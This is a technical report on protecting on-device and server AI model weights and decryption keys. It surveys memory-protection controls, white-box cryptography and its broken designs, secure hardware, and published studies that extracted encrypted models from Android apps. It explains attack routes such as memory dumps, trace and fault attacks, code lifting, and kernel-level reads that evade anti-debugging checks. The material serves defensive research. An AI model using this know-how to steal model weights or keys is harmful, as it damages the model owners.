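Windows has protected processes, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista to guard copy-protected media and later extended to security services. The kernel blocks ordinary programs from reading a protected process's memory, even when an administrator runs them. A protected process needs a special signature that Microsoft grants mainly to its own components and to makers of anti-malware software, so a developer can't simply turn on the protection for an ordinary app that contains a model. An administrator who gets a malicious or faulty driver into the kernel can remove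 the protection, and Microsoft doesn't treat it as a security boundary against administrators.

Any Mac developer can turn on Apple's hardened runtime when signing an app. It stops other software from injecting code into the app, and it blocks debuggers unless the developer has signed the app with an entitlement (a permission in the signature) that allows them. System Integrity Protection, a part of macOS, applies this rule even to administrators. But a Mac's owner can restart in recovery mode and turn System Integrity Protection off, so the hardened runtime protects an app's model weights better against malware than against the owner.

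| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a process as not dumpable | Core dumps; reads by ordinary processes | Administrators with the debugging capability; swap; snapshots |
| Yama, modes 1 and 2 | Reads by the same user's unrelated programs | Administrators; some processes outside a user namespace |
| Yama, mode 3 | All debugger attachment and the reads that need the same permission | Code in the kernel; crash dumps, swap and snapshots |
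| Excluding regions from core dumps | Weights and keys in crash files | Every read of the live process |
| Locking pages | Copies in swap | Hibernation, core dumps, live reads |
| memfd_secret | Swap, hibernation and simple reads through a kernel flaw | A kernel that rebuilds the mapping; control of the owning process; the hypervisor |
| Lockdown, confidentiality mode | An administrator's ordinary routes to kernel memory | Ptrace; flaws in the kernel and in signed modules |
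| Windows protected processes | Reads by other programs, including an administrator's | Malicious or faulty drivers; most developers cannot use it |
| Apple's hardened runtime | Debuggers and injected code | An owner who turns off System Integrity Protection |

### Erasing buffers after use

Controls on reading memory can fail, so a program should overwrite a key before freeing the memory that holds it. Under one Linux option for giving back unneeded pages, the kernel may not free them until memory runs short. The kernel fills pages with zeros before another process can use them, so ordinary programs cannot read a key left behind, but anyone who copies the machine's whole memory before the kernel clears it can.

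Compilers remove code that has no effect on a program's results, including code that writes zeros over a buffer the program never reads again. The finished program then lacks the erasing step that appears in the source code. Programmers avoid this with special functions, such as SecureZeroMemory on Windows, that the compiler has to keep.

Copies of the key are harder to deal with. The key may pass through a network library's buffer on its way from the key server, and a cipher expands it into a longer series of derived keys. The processor's registers may spill onto the stack, where a program keeps temporary values. In languages such as Python, the programmer often cannot overwrite a string, only drop it and wait for the runtime to reuse the memory. Erasing one buffer is of little use if others still hold the key. Careful developers therefore confine the key to a small piece of native code,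 lock its memory page before the key arrives, and overwrite the key before unlocking the page.

The benefit of erasing a secret from memory depends on how long the program needs it. Suppose a server runs for 30 days and needs its key only for the first 10 seconds. If it then erases every copy, the key is in memory for about 1/260,000 of that time, and an attacker who breaks in on the second day can't read it there. The weights are in use for all 30 days, so the attacker can still copy them. Erasing the key helps less on a phone that may need it for every request, as in the FlexServe design.

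A server can still erase the copy of the weights left in main memory after the GPU has received its own. Crash dumps, swap and most of the other routes in the table then no longer expose the weights. Erasing the main-memory copy takes a little planning because some serving programs keep it so they can reload the GPU quickly.

### Whether the controls reach GPU memory

Most of these controls apply to pages of main memory, so they do not protect weights in HBM. Locking pages has no effect on HBM, and memfd_secret creates regions only in main memory. According to the core page of the Linux manual, core dumps never include memory-mapped I/O pages, through which a processor reaches a device's memory, so an ordinary crash dump should not contain the contents of HBM. But NVIDIA's debugging tools can produce a separate GPU core dump after an error on the card, and this can include HBM. Excluding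 a region from the ordinary dump has no effect on the GPU dump.

Restrictions on debugging help protect data in HBM indirectly. The serving process is allowed to copy data back from HBM through the GPU driver, so an attacker who takes control of the process with a debugger can do the same. Yama or marking the process as not dumpable can prevent the attacker from taking control this way, but the kernel's permission check doesn't govern the driver's own access to HBM.

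Checkpointing removes the separation between GPU memory and main memory. Since 2024, NVIDIA's driver has been able to suspend a process that is using a GPU. The driver waits for the work in progress to finish, copies the process's GPU memory into main memory and releases the GPU. Another tool can then save the whole process to disk and restore it later, possibly on a different machine. Operators use this to move long-running jobs and to start a model server in seconds by restoring one that has already loaded its weights.

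A checkpoint puts the plaintext weights back into main memory, where the program may have carefully erased them, and then writes them to a file. CRIU, the usual Linux tool for writing the file, relies on ptrace, so Yama's mode 3 should block it, but probably won't stop the driver from copying the weights into main memory. An operator who wants checkpoints therefore has to allow that much debugging. Because the resulting files contain the plaintext weights, the operator should encrypt them and limit who can create them.

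### Thistle's design

Thistle, which makes security software for embedded devices, combines several of these controls to protect a model on an edge device, such as a camera that runs the model locally. Its design uses Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal world for the main operating system and a secure world for a few trusted programs.

A loader in the normal world reads the encrypted model file and passes it to a trusted program in the secure world, where the key is in protected storage. The trusted program decrypts the model, and the plaintext goes into a buffer that belongs to the normal world's kernel. The loader never holds the plaintext. When an application asks to map the buffer into its own memory, a kernel module checks the application's signature and, if it is valid, grants read-only access. The buffer looks like an ordinary file to the application, so existing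 inference software should need few changes.

The design protects the key better than the weights. An attacker who reads the buffer gets this one model but not the key, so he cannot decrypt future versions from their files. The weights leave TrustZone before the application uses them, and from then on only the normal kernel controls access to them.

Thistle states openly that a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check entirely unless the operator locks down the rest of the system. Its list of requirements corresponds closely to the gaps in the table:

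- Secure boot verifies the kernel as the device starts, and dm-verity detects changes to the files on disk, including the approved application.
- Compulsory module signing and lockdown in confidentiality mode keep an administrator from loading code that reads the buffer or reading kernel memory directly.
- Yama's mode 3 prevents him from waiting until the approved application has mapped the buffer and then attaching a debugger to it.

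With all of these controls in place, an attacker needs a flaw in the kernel, the module or the approved application. A flaw in the application may be the easiest to find, since inference software is large and handles outside input. If the operator signs a general-purpose Python interpreter, the module admits any script that the interpreter runs. The inference software also creates new copies of the weights outside the protected buffer if it rearranges them for speed or sends them to an accelerator. The debugging restriction still covers copies in the application's memory, but the signature check doesn't.

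Thistle labels its example of use hypothetical and reports no test results, so the design can be judged only on the argument for it. That argument holds against a thief who has copied the device's storage or broken into an unrelated program, but it fails against an attacker who controls the kernel, because the kernel holds the buffer, runs the module that checks signatures, and enforces Yama's ban on debugging.

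## Hiding decryption keys in a running program

Thistle's design keeps the model's key in hardware that the main operating system cannot read. Many programs lack such hardware and must hold the key in ordinary memory, at least briefly. Attackers have good reason to look for it there first, because a 32-byte key decrypts the whole model file. The same key also decrypts later versions of the model if the developer reused it.

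A key is also easier to find than its size suggests. AES, the most widely used cipher, expands a 256-bit key into 15 round keys, which take up 240 bytes. Each round key is computed from the earlier ones by a fixed public rule. Someone who scans a memory dump for bytes that fit the rule can find the key without knowing where the program put it.

### Splitting and masking a key

The simplest defence is to split the key. A program can pick a random number *a* as long as the key *k* and store *a* and *b* = *k* ⊕ *a* in different places. XOR (⊕) compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Neither *a* nor *b* alone carries any information about the key, but *a* ⊕ *b* restores it.

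An ordinary cipher needs the whole key, so the program has to combine the shares before it can decrypt anything. For *CREBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 432 small test programs from 48 ciphers. Some programs stored the key whole, some stored it in fragments, and some generated it from a fixed starting number. They point out that in all three cases, anyone who runs the program and reads its memory at the right moment gets the finished key. The hard part is finding where in memory to look and when.

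Three experienced reverse engineers worked on 48 of the hardest programs, with two hours for each, and recovered nearly all the keys. They had more trouble identifying the cipher, because these programs also masked the constants that analysts use to recognise it. Masking cut the number of ciphers a signature-matching tool could identify from 20 of 48 to 1.

Language models did worse than the experts. The best of the eight that Chen and colleagues tested, a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fully decrypted the hidden message in 59% of all the programs. On the 48 programs that the experts attempted, it succeeded in 39.6% with three tries each, while the experts succeeded in 89.6% with one. Its successors may well have narrowed the gap. The benchmark did not include professional obfuscation tools, which rewrite code to make it hard to understand, so a commercial product would probably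 resist both experts and models for longer.

### White-box AES

White-box cryptography tries never to assemble the key. Its designers assume the attacker can observe and change everything the program does. Stanley Chow and three colleagues published the first white-box version of AES in 2002.

AES processes 16 bytes at a time in a series of rounds. In a typical round, it XORs each byte with a byte of the round key, replaces the result using a public substitution table *S*, and mixes the bytes together. Chow and colleagues merged the key and the substitution into a single lookup table for each byte:

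*T*(*x*) = *S*(*x* ⊕ *k*)

The program then looks up *T*(*x*) and never handles *k*. But the table gives the key byte away. Anyone can look up *T*(0), which equals *S*(*k*), and reverse the public table *S* to get *k*. Chow and colleagues therefore disguised the tables with secret random permutations, called encodings. The program stores this instead of *T*:

*T*′ = *g* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹

The stored table removes the disguise *f* that an earlier table put on the input, applies *T*, and puts a new disguise *g* on the output. The next table removes *g*, and so on. The disguises cancel out over the whole calculation, but every intermediate value in memory is disguised. A single table reveals nothing about its key byte, because any other key byte could produce the same table with some choice of *f* and *g*.

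### Algebraic and trace attacks

This method is weak because an attacker has all the tables. In 2004, Olivier Billet and two colleagues combined the tables of a whole AES round, which cancels the disguises between those tables and leaves only the ones at the edges of the round. Because the structure of AES is public, the attacker can work out the remaining disguises step by step and then the key.

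In 2010, Mohamed Karroumi presented a version of the scheme designed to withstand this attack, but *Revisiting the BGE Attack on a White-Box AES Implementation* (De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel, 2013) showed that it was the same as the original and equally vulnerable. *Another Nail in the Coffin of White-Box AES Implementations* (Lepoint and Rivain, 2013) described a different efficient attack on the 2002 design.

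Algebraic attacks require an understanding of the program's design, but since 2015 researchers have adapted attacks on physical chips to software, and these require almost none. The attacker runs the program on many known inputs and records a trace of the intermediate values in each run. He then guesses one byte of the key and calculates what some intermediate bit of AES should have been in every run. If the guess is right, the predictions correlate with values in the traces, because the small encodings don't hide the bit completely. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

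In a fault attack, an attacker changes a value during the calculation and studies the resulting errors in the output. Charlès and Udovenko (2025) note in *Haystack ciphers* that faults in software, unlike those in a physical chip, are precise to the bit and always succeed.

One defense against these attacks splits every bit *x* inside the calculation into random shares, *x* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*ₙ, so that no single recorded value correlates with *x*. But software traces contain no noise, so an attacker can solve a system of linear equations to find which recorded values add up to the predicted bit. Designers then tried a nonlinear split, *x* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂*x*₃. The product of two random bits is 0 three times out of four, so *x* equals *x*₁ 75% of the time and the correlation returns. Combining the two kinds of split stops both attacks, but not a more general one that includes products of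 recorded values in its equations.

### The WhibOx contests

Companies use white-box cryptography in copy protection and mobile payments, often with their own secret designs. In the public WhibOx contests, designers submit white-box source code with a hidden key, and anyone can try to extract the key.

| Year | Cipher or signature method | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES-128 | 94 | 28 days |
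| 2019 | AES-128 | 27 | 51 days, for three entries |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 2 days at most |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | Almost 5 days |

Attackers eventually broke every entry. *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* (Alpirez Bock and Treff, 2020) found that most of the 2017 entries lasted only a few hours. The 2017 winner survived for 28 days according to the WhibOx 2019 contest page, or 29 according to the WhibOx results slides. Three of the 2019 entries were still unbroken when that contest closed, only 20 days after the submission deadline, but attackers broke them later.

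The AES contests are the better guide for encrypted models, since ECDSA produces digital signatures and doesn't decrypt files. Their results could understate what a commercial product achieves, because the 2019 rules limited each program to 20 MB and one second per run. On the other hand, participants competed mainly for prestige. Even when WhibOx (2024) offered cash, the prizes totalled $2,000. An attacker seeking a model that cost millions to train could pay for far more work.

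Changing keys every few days doesn't protect a model if attackers can extract a hidden key in weeks. An attacker who saved an old encrypted file and the program that opens it can take as long as necessary to extract that key, and the old weights will still work.

### White-box designs since 2025

Shi, Gao and colleagues (*WBSLT*, 2026) searched the literature from 2002 to 2025 and found 11 papers that offered a concrete white-box scheme for AES or similarly structured ciphers. Others had extracted keys from all of them soon after publication. The researchers blame designs that protect each table separately, and propose one that leaves part of each table's calculation to the next, so that an attacker can't easily tell where one step ends. They add masking and shuffling to counter trace and fault attacks.

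They argue that their design resists the known attacks, but acknowledge that no white-box encryption scheme has a formal security proof. Eleven earlier designs have failed, so developers should not rely on this one until it has survived several years of outside attacks. In a paper last revised in April 2026, Charlès and Udovenko consider even resistance to automated attacks an open problem, plausibly feasible with existing tools but not yet clearly achieved.

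The new design is also slow. The optimised version of white-box AES uses 9.78 MB of tables and encrypts 0.18 to 3.29 MB per second on the devices that Shi and colleagues tested, which drew less than 4 watts. Even at the top speed, processing a 16 GB model would take 81 minutes. A server would be faster, but a developer would still probably use the white-box cipher only to unwrap other keys. In a file format like CryptoTensors, which uses a separate key for each tensor, 300 keys would total 9.6 KB and take less than a tenth of a second to unwrap. The program would then hold those keys in ordinary memory, where an attacker could read them without breaking the white-box cipher.

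### The obfuscation theorem

White-box cryptography is a special case of obfuscation. An ideal form, called virtual black-box obfuscation, would turn any program into an equivalent one whose code let an attacker efficiently work out only what he could also work out by choosing inputs and observing outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

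The proof constructs programs that no one can obfuscate. In simplified form, such a program contains two long secret numbers, α and β. If the input is α, it returns β, and for any other number it returns 0. In a second mode, it takes another program as input, runs it on α, and reveals a secret if the result is β. Someone who can only send inputs has practically no chance of guessing α or writing a program that returns β, but anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program its own code as input and get the secret.

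Barak and colleagues extended the result to encryption. They constructed ciphers that are secure in normal use but reveal their key to anyone who has a program that encrypts with it. Therefore, no method can turn every secure cipher into a secure white-box version.

The theorem does not rule out obfuscating particular programs. Cryptographers have since found ways to obfuscate some simple ones, such as a program that only checks a password. AES isn't one of the artificial ciphers in the proof, so a secure white-box AES may exist. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) defines white-box security relative to a chosen goal, which an implementation must meet even when the attacker has its code. A practical product may only need to keep its key from being extracted, which is a much weaker goal than revealing nothing at all.

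The theorem also does not rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that, given two equivalent programs of the same size, nobody can tell which one was obfuscated. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build it from well-established assumptions, but it is far too slow to use. De Sutter and colleagues excluded this kind of cryptographic obfuscation from their survey because they did not consider it ready for practical use. The reason not to rely on white-box AES today is therefore its record of broken designs, not the theorem.

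### Keys in processor registers

Another approach is to use ordinary AES but keep the key out of main memory. TRESOR, a 2011 modification of the Linux kernel, was designed to resist cold-boot attacks, in which a thief reads memory chips shortly after cutting the power. It stores the key in four processor registers that normally hold the addresses of a debugger's breakpoints, and which together hold 256 bits on a 64-bit processor. As a result, debuggers can't use hardware breakpoints. TRESOR calculates the round keys inside the processor each time it needs them, and prevents interruptions during the calculation because the kernel would otherwise save the processor's registers to memory.

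TRESOR protects the key from someone who can only read main memory, because a memory dump contains neither the key nor its round keys. But code running in the kernel can read the registers, so someone who can also write to memory can get the key. In 2012, Erik-Oliver Blass and William Robertson showed that a malicious device could do this by using DMA to write code into the kernel's memory. A hypervisor can also read a virtual machine's registers directly, and it saves them in every snapshot.

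### Secure chips

A secure chip can hold a key and use it without releasing it to the main processor. Many computers have one for protecting disk encryption keys and signing messages, but these chips are not built to decrypt gigabytes of data. At 1 MB per second, decrypting a 16 GB model would take nearly four and a half hours. Developers usually have the chip decrypt a file key and pass it to the main processor, which decrypts the weights. This leaves the file key in main memory, although the chip's own key stays protected.

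A faster chip could decrypt the whole file, so the file key could stay inside the chip too. An attacker who controls the computer could still get the decrypted file without the key by sending the encrypted file to the chip, as the legitimate program does. The chip can require that the machine has started approved software before it decrypts anything, much as a remote server can require attestation before it releases a key. The protection then depends on the approved software having no flaws.

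Secure chips limit the damage because an attacker can use the key only while he has access to the chip. He can't extract the key and use it later to decrypt new models. To keep the current model, he has to copy its weights.

### Copying the decrypted weights

*How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), a study of encryption for chip designs, names resistance to key extraction and resistance to code lifting as the two main goals of white-box cryptography. In code lifting, the attacker copies the decryption routine and runs it without learning the key. Shi and colleagues accept that an attacker with full privileges can decrypt files this way, and that a white-box decryption program can only make this more laborious.

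An attacker often doesn't need the key to steal an AI model. The loader has to decrypt the weights before the program can use them, so the attacker can wait until it has finished and copy the result. This works even if the key is protected by a perfect white-box cipher, kept in registers or held in a secure chip, because the weights still end up in memory as plaintext. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) captured plaintext models from the memory of mobile apps that had encrypted their model files several times over, or had encrypted the code as well as the model.

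Apple's encryption for Core ML, its framework for running models in apps, has the same limit. The phone gets the key from Apple's servers, so the developer doesn't have to hide one in the app, but the decrypted model still ends up in memory.

Hiding the key is still worthwhile against a thief who has only the file. It can also force an attacker inside a data centre to move the weights, which are far larger, instead of the key.

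### Decrypting one layer at a time

A program could decrypt each layer just before using it and erase it afterwards, so that the weights are never all in plaintext at once. For a 16 GB model with 32 equal layers, a single memory dump would then capture about 0.5 GB of plaintext weights, or about 3% of the total.

Decryption takes too much computation for an ordinary chat service. Producing a token requires a pass through all 16 GB, so giving one user 50 tokens a second means decrypting 800 GB per second. Ordinary AES is far faster than white-box AES because server processors have special instructions for it. The comparison below assumes that one core decrypts 5 GB per second with ordinary AES, a realistic round figure.

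| Cipher | Speed | Decrypting 16 GB once | Needed for 800 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AES on one processor core | 5 GB/s (assumed) | 3.2 seconds | 160 cores |
| Fastest white-box AES result from Shi and colleagues | 3.29 MB/s | 81 minutes | About 243,000 copies |

Adding processor cores would not be enough, because the decrypted weights would still have to cross the processor-to-GPU connection, which carries far less than 800 GB per second on ordinary servers. The GPU could decrypt the weights itself, but it would then need the key, and decryption would use some of the computing power available to the model.

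A server usually processes requests in batches, so one decrypted layer can serve every request in the batch. With 64 users at 50 tokens a second each, the server produces 3,200 tokens a second and decrypts 0.25 GB per token instead of 16 GB. But it still makes 50 passes a second, so it has to decrypt 800 GB per second. That total falls only if the server makes fewer passes per second. At 5 passes a second, it decrypts 80 GB per second, which takes 16 cores, but each user gets only 5 tokens a second. That could suit overnight jobs, where nobody is waiting for an answer. Reading a prompt also takes less decryption per token, because a single pass can process many prompt tokens.

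Even where the speed is acceptable, the security benefit is small. An attacker who can keep reading memory sees every layer during one pass, which takes 20 milliseconds at 50 passes a second. The program also needs its key for as long as it runs, so it can no longer erase the key after startup. If the key is in main memory, a single dump that captures 3% of the weights also captures the key to decrypt the rest.

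## Tests that extracted models from protected apps

Researchers examining encrypted models in real apps have often found the whole model readable in memory while the app was running. Sun and colleagues published the first large survey in 2020. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and identified 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. They checked whether each of these apps encrypted its stored model file, then ran some of the apps that did and tried to copy the decrypted model from memory.

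### Encryption at rest

Sun and colleagues recognised encrypted files by their entropy, which measures how unpredictable a file's bytes are on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted data looks random and scores almost 8, while the unencrypted model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also score high, so the researchers excluded them by file type.

Of the 1,468 apps studied, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models, so anyone could get the models by downloading and unpacking the app. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. The difference may come partly from the software that developers used. About 79% of apps that used models from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition, had encrypted models, but only around 20% of apps built on Google's TensorFlow did. SenseTime's customers could get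 encryption as part of the product, while most other developers had to add it themselves.

Protection was less common among individual models. Of the 6,522 in the survey, 4,254 were unencrypted, which is 65%, although the paper gives 77%.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same static tool on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. The tool extracted 48.81% of all models in plaintext, and 33.83% of the distinct ones. The success rate rose over the four years covered, even though more defences had become available.

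Nayan and colleagues suspect that many developers leave models unencrypted because the available tools fit too few apps. Most commercial protections work only with one vendor's products, and the few research tools focus on TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of the models the team collected. Slow decryption doesn't explain the lack of encryption, since the team decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

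Large companies leave models unencrypted too. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, examined a Google service for Android that detects nudity in images so that Google Messages can blur them. The researchers, who work at the company Skyld AI, searched the service's files without running it and found an ordinary TensorFlow Lite model file, which began with the format's identifying marker. They did not need to attack the running service, so their result does not show how well Google protects models in memory.

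The model was in a compact format meant only for running it, but this didn't protect it either. To save space, the format stores each weight as an 8-bit integer *q*, along with a scale *s* and an offset *z* that the phone needs for its calculations. Anyone who has the file can recover approximately the original weight *w*:

*w* ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*)

For example, if *s* = 0.02 and *z* = 5, a stored value of 55 stands for a weight of about 1. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt the model this way and saw no significant difference between its behaviour and the original's.

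### Copying models from running apps

For the memory test, Sun and colleagues chose 82 apps that their static tool had marked as encrypting models. They picked 23 of the 47 such apps on Google Play at random. They selected another 59 from the 819 in the Chinese stores, favouring widely used models and a variety of app types. They ran each app for up to two hours on a phone they controlled, using instrumentation to watch for decrypted models. They kept the method simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no exceptional skill.

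They got the model to run in 29 of the 82 apps and extracted it from 18. The paper gives the extraction rate as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%. The 18 apps are 22% of all 82.

The method worked because apps typically decrypt a model into a block of memory and then free the block without erasing the model. The paper lists 15 of the extracted models. The researchers captured 12 of them from blocks that the apps were about to free. They captured the other three while the app was loading the model, from the memory it used for decryption, and from a copy of its working memory.

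If those apps had overwritten the models before freeing the memory, the researchers would have missed the models at that point but could still have tried to capture them earlier. Companies' own file formats didn't reliably hide models either, because a decrypted model usually occupied a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file.

Many apps also shared models. Only 22% of the encrypted models appeared in just one app, and one model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, appeared in 81. Sun and colleagues extracted models used in 347 apps, or 40% of those with encrypted models (the paper gives 43%), without attacking all of them. A thief can take a shared model from whichever app is easiest to attack, so a developer gains little from defending a model that a less secure app also uses.

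*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns that someone who extracts a model from one device can also use it to design inputs that fool copies of the model on other devices.

Some suppliers' software checks a licence before decrypting a model. Sun and colleagues found that developers often shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, where another company could copy it. They found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. A licence for unlimited offline use of one supplier's software cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year, so even two hours of skilled work per app would cost far less.

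### Double encryption and encrypted inputs

A few developers had added more protection. One loan app used models to read identity cards and check that the customer was a live person. Its developer had encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive, and encrypted the archive too. Sun and colleagues found six decrypted models in the app's memory, though the app had only two encrypted model files. The second layer of encryption didn't help because the app had to remove both layers before it could use the models.

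Another app, which read text from images, encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The app decrypted the code at startup and ran it in a built-in web browser. The researchers' usual method failed because this app managed memory differently, but they found the model in a copy of the app's working memory.

The developer of a malware detector took the opposite approach, leaving the model file readable but encrypting the model's inputs. These inputs were more than a thousand measurements of each app the detector examined, such as the permissions the app requested. The developer apparently assumed that a thief who didn't know what the measurements were couldn't use the model. But the detector had to decrypt the inputs before running the model, and Sun and colleagues captured them at that point.

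Nayan and colleagues describe a related defence, MMGuard, which adds an extra input to the model. The model gives wrong answers unless that input contains a secret token. This makes the model file less useful on its own, but the app has to supply the token each time, so someone who can watch the app's memory should be able to copy the token too.

A thief might be able to use a model without extracting its weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports results for DeMistify, a tool that finds the parts of an app that run its model and generates a script to reuse them. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 82.73%. As with code lifting, encryption does little to prevent this reuse. But the thief still depends on the app's code and may not get weights he can retrain.

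### What the failures mean

Sun and colleagues never got the model to run in 53 of their 82 apps. Many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account, which the researchers didn't have. Others couldn't be installed on their test phones or didn't work with the instrumentation tool. An attacker in the right country can open a bank account, so these failures mostly reflect the researchers' circumstances.

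In another 11 apps, the model ran but the researchers couldn't capture it. They attribute this to the limits of their tool, which could miss a model if, for example, the app used its own method of managing memory. Some failures may also have occurred because apps detected the instrumentation, but the researchers don't say how many did so deliberately.

Nayan and colleagues tried the same memory method on newer apps. Only 27 of the roughly 3,000 distinct models were both encrypted and in a format the tool could handle. They picked 10 of these at random and failed to get a complete, usable model from any of them. Some apps blocked instrumentation, some never ran the model, and some again required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. The researchers also had trouble working out where a model began and ended in memory.

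These results don't show that app protection improved greatly between 2020 and 2024. The older study's 62% rate leaves out every app whose model never ran, while the newer result of 0 out of 10 includes them. The older study's 22% rate is a fairer comparison. At that rate, a sample of 10 would produce no successes about one time in 12, so chance could explain the difference. The tool was also out of date because developers had moved to model formats it didn't recognise.

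Published attacks are often hard to repeat. Nayan and colleagues examined 25 attacks and 25 defences, and gave two graduate students up to a week to get each project's public code working. They list 8 of the attacks and 16 of the defences as reproduced. The 2020 study is one of the 8, presumably because its static tool still worked. Some of the defences worked only in limited conditions. For example, the team repeated the published results of ShadowNet, which runs part of a model in a phone's protected hardware, but couldn't test it on the models they had collected from apps.

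### A better extraction method

In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed to extract models from finished apps so that app stores could add watermarks to them. A watermark is a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. In a pilot study on several apps, the 2020 memory method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models.

The failures had two causes. Some apps used decryption functions the tool didn't cover, so it captured memory that didn't contain a valid model. In other cases, it captured a model but missed some of its metadata, such as the descriptions of its inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues counted such a model as a failure because it wouldn't run normally. But for a developer who wants to keep weights secret, it is closer to a leak, since a patient thief could try to work out the missing information.

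Huang and colleagues filled in the missing metadata with data exchanged in the app's function calls, which they recorded while the model ran. They had no general solution for unknown decryption functions.

The researchers then tested both methods on 403 Google Play apps with TensorFlow Lite models. These apps contained 1,345 plaintext models and 21 encrypted ones. The new method extracted 19 of the encrypted models (90.48%), while the 2020 method extracted 7 (33.33%). The researchers had searched for models by their usual file names, so they may have missed encrypted models that developers had hidden under other names.

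The paper also gives extraction times for five of the apps. The two encrypted models took 55 and 63 seconds, while the three plaintext models took between 20 and 31 seconds. Once the tool existed, encryption delayed the attack by less than a minute. These times don't include building the tool and finding out how it failed.

The headline success rate in *THEMIS*, 81.14%, is for watermarking. Huang and colleagues put working, watermarked models back into 327 of the 403 apps. They attribute the 76 failures to unknown decryption functions and to protections that stop an altered app from running. Since only two models resisted extraction, the protections against altered apps must account for at least 74 of the failures, and the researchers could still copy the models in those apps.

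| Study | Plaintext models in stored apps | Encrypted models extracted from running apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | In 602 of 1,468 apps (41%) | From 18 of 29 apps whose model ran; 82 apps tried |
| Nayan and colleagues | 48.81% of 16,500 models | 0 of 10, with the 2020 method |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,345 of 1,366 models (98%) | 19 of 21; 7 of 21 with the 2020 method |
| Guyomard and colleagues | The one model examined | Not tested |

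### Language models on phones and PCs

All four studies tested Android apps with small models. The extracted models that Sun and colleagues listed in 2020 were between 60 KB and 20 MB and did tasks such as face tracking. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues extracted were under 30 MB. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 GB even at one byte per parameter, which is 400 times the size of the largest model Sun and colleagues listed.

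Comparable measurements for language models on phones or PCs are still hard to find in 2026, and recent papers rely on the older numbers. The 2026 review repeats those of Nayan and colleagues. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running language models in a phone's protected hardware, cites the 2020 study as evidence that most apps leave their models completely unprotected. That somewhat overstates the result, since the study found this in 41% of apps, although most individual models were unencrypted.

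The size of language models probably doesn't protect them much on a phone, because the owner can copy 8 GB from the device without anyone noticing. A large model is also hard to hide in memory. But if the app splits the weights among many blocks or loads them only as needed, the model may be harder to reassemble, and a tool built to find one small file in one block could fail.

Guyomard and colleagues point out that most apps run their models with one of a few inference engines, the programs that read a model file and run its calculations. Most of these engines are open source, so an attacker can study how they load a model and watch for that step in an app. Language models also run on standard engines, so they probably have the same weakness. Some apps, however, use models with public weights, so their developers have no weights to keep secret.

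### Well-defended apps

These studies are good evidence that encrypting a model file doesn't protect the model once an app has decrypted it into ordinary memory. A few successful extractions are enough to show this, even without a representative sample of apps.

The studies don't show how likely an attacker is to extract the model from a particular well-defended app. Huang and colleagues succeeded with 19 of the 21 encrypted models they tested. Even if those 21 were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The uncertainty is greater if several of the models came from the same supplier, because one method would then probably work on all of them.

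None of the studies compares apps that have strong anti-debugging or instrumentation detection with apps that don't. A strongly protected app could easily have been counted as a failure, along with apps that wouldn't install. The analyser that Steinböck and colleagues used failed on most of the heavily protected apps they tried, which is some evidence that strong protection stops standard tools. But they were studying many apps, and an attacker who wants one valuable model can spend months on a single app.

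Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for better hardware support.

It would be risky to trust an app just because a published tool has failed to extract its model. In the *THEMIS* tests, 14 of the 21 encrypted models resisted the 2020 method, but only 2 resisted the improved one. The other 12 became easier to steal because the method improved, which required no mistake or change by their developers.

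## Why kernel and hypervisor access defeats software checks

Some of the apps in these tests blocked the researchers' instrumentation, which had to run inside the app. An attacker can avoid such checks by working from the kernel or the hypervisor, which control the information the checks receive about the machine.

Someone who controls the kernel or hypervisor can read the program's memory unnoticed and falsify the answers to its checks. Falsifying answers is harder than reading memory, because they have to foresee each check and keep the answers consistent with one another, whereas reading changes nothing that a check could find.

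### What the kernel can read and falsify

Code inside the kernel can read a process's memory without passing a permission check or becoming its tracer. It finds the process's pages through the translation tables and copies them, so the TracerPid field stays at zero. Yama's mode 3 has no effect because it applies only to requests that processes make to the kernel. Reciprocal self-debugging doesn't prevent this either, because the kernel can copy the memory of both processes even while their debugger slots are full.

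An attacker with kernel or hypervisor access can copy a program's memory on one processor core while the program runs on others, so a timing check has little delay to measure. The copy is often inconsistent because some pages change before they are copied. But model weights don't change while the service runs, so the attacker can copy them slowly and still get an exact copy.

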